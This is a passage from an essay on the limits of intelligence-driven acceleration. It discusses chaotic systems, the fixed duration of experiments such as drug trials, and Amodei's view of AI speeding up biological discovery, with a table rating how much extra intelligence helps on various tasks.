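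He lists intrinsic unpredictability among the limits, and suspects that a whole economy behaves somewhat like a chaotic system and that no central planner could therefore manage it well. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told him that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now have enough data to understand their customers better than any decentralised process could. If so, some of the complexity that seemed unavoidable was only a lack of information.

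Experiments limit progress even when their results are predictable enough to be useful. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished. Suppose that developing a drug takes five years of thinking and five years of experiments. If an agent thinks I times as fast, the project takes

5/I + 5

years. Thinking ten times faster reduces this to 5.5 years, and thinking a hundred times faster reduces it to 5.05. No amount of speed can bring it below five. But the agent that thinks a hundred times faster still finishes about five months before the one that thinks ten times faster, and that may be enough to win the patent.

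A smarter agent might also shorten the five years of experiments by choosing them better or running more of them at once. Amodei expects much of the acceleration in biology to come from AI designing and directing research as well as analysing results. He thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Many of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as better microscopes and CRISPR. He argues that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

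His evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, frequently in small projects that others thought unpromising. That suggests skill, but successful scientists also find it easier to attract money and good colleagues, which helps them succeed again. Having ten times as many tools wouldn't necessarily mean curing diseases ten times as fast, because doctors would still have to test the treatments on people.

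The table gives rough judgements for different kinds of task, assuming the agent starts at about the level of the best people using today's tools.

| Task | Gain from extra intelligence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Playing tic-tac-toe | None | People can already play perfectly |
| Calling a fair coin toss | None | No available information helps |
| Finding the shortest route on a fixed map | Almost none | Existing software is very close to the best answer |
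| Forecasting a chaotic system with the same instruments | Little | Errors grow exponentially |
| Choosing between theories without enough data | Little until new data arrive | Several theories fit what people already know |
| Testing a drug in patients | Little at first | The body takes time to respond |
| Inventing research tools | Probably much | Good ideas can go unnoticed for years |
| Playing repeated games of skill against weaker opponents | Much | Repetition averages out luck |

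How much these limits hold an agent back also depends on whether it can choose its tasks. An agent that wants money can write software or trade shares instead of betting on coin tosses. When there are many ways to reach a goal, the agent can pick the one where its intelligence helps most. But it can't avoid a slow step that the goal requires. Even if an AI invents a new drug in an afternoon, researchers will still have to follow patients for five years to learn its effects over that period.
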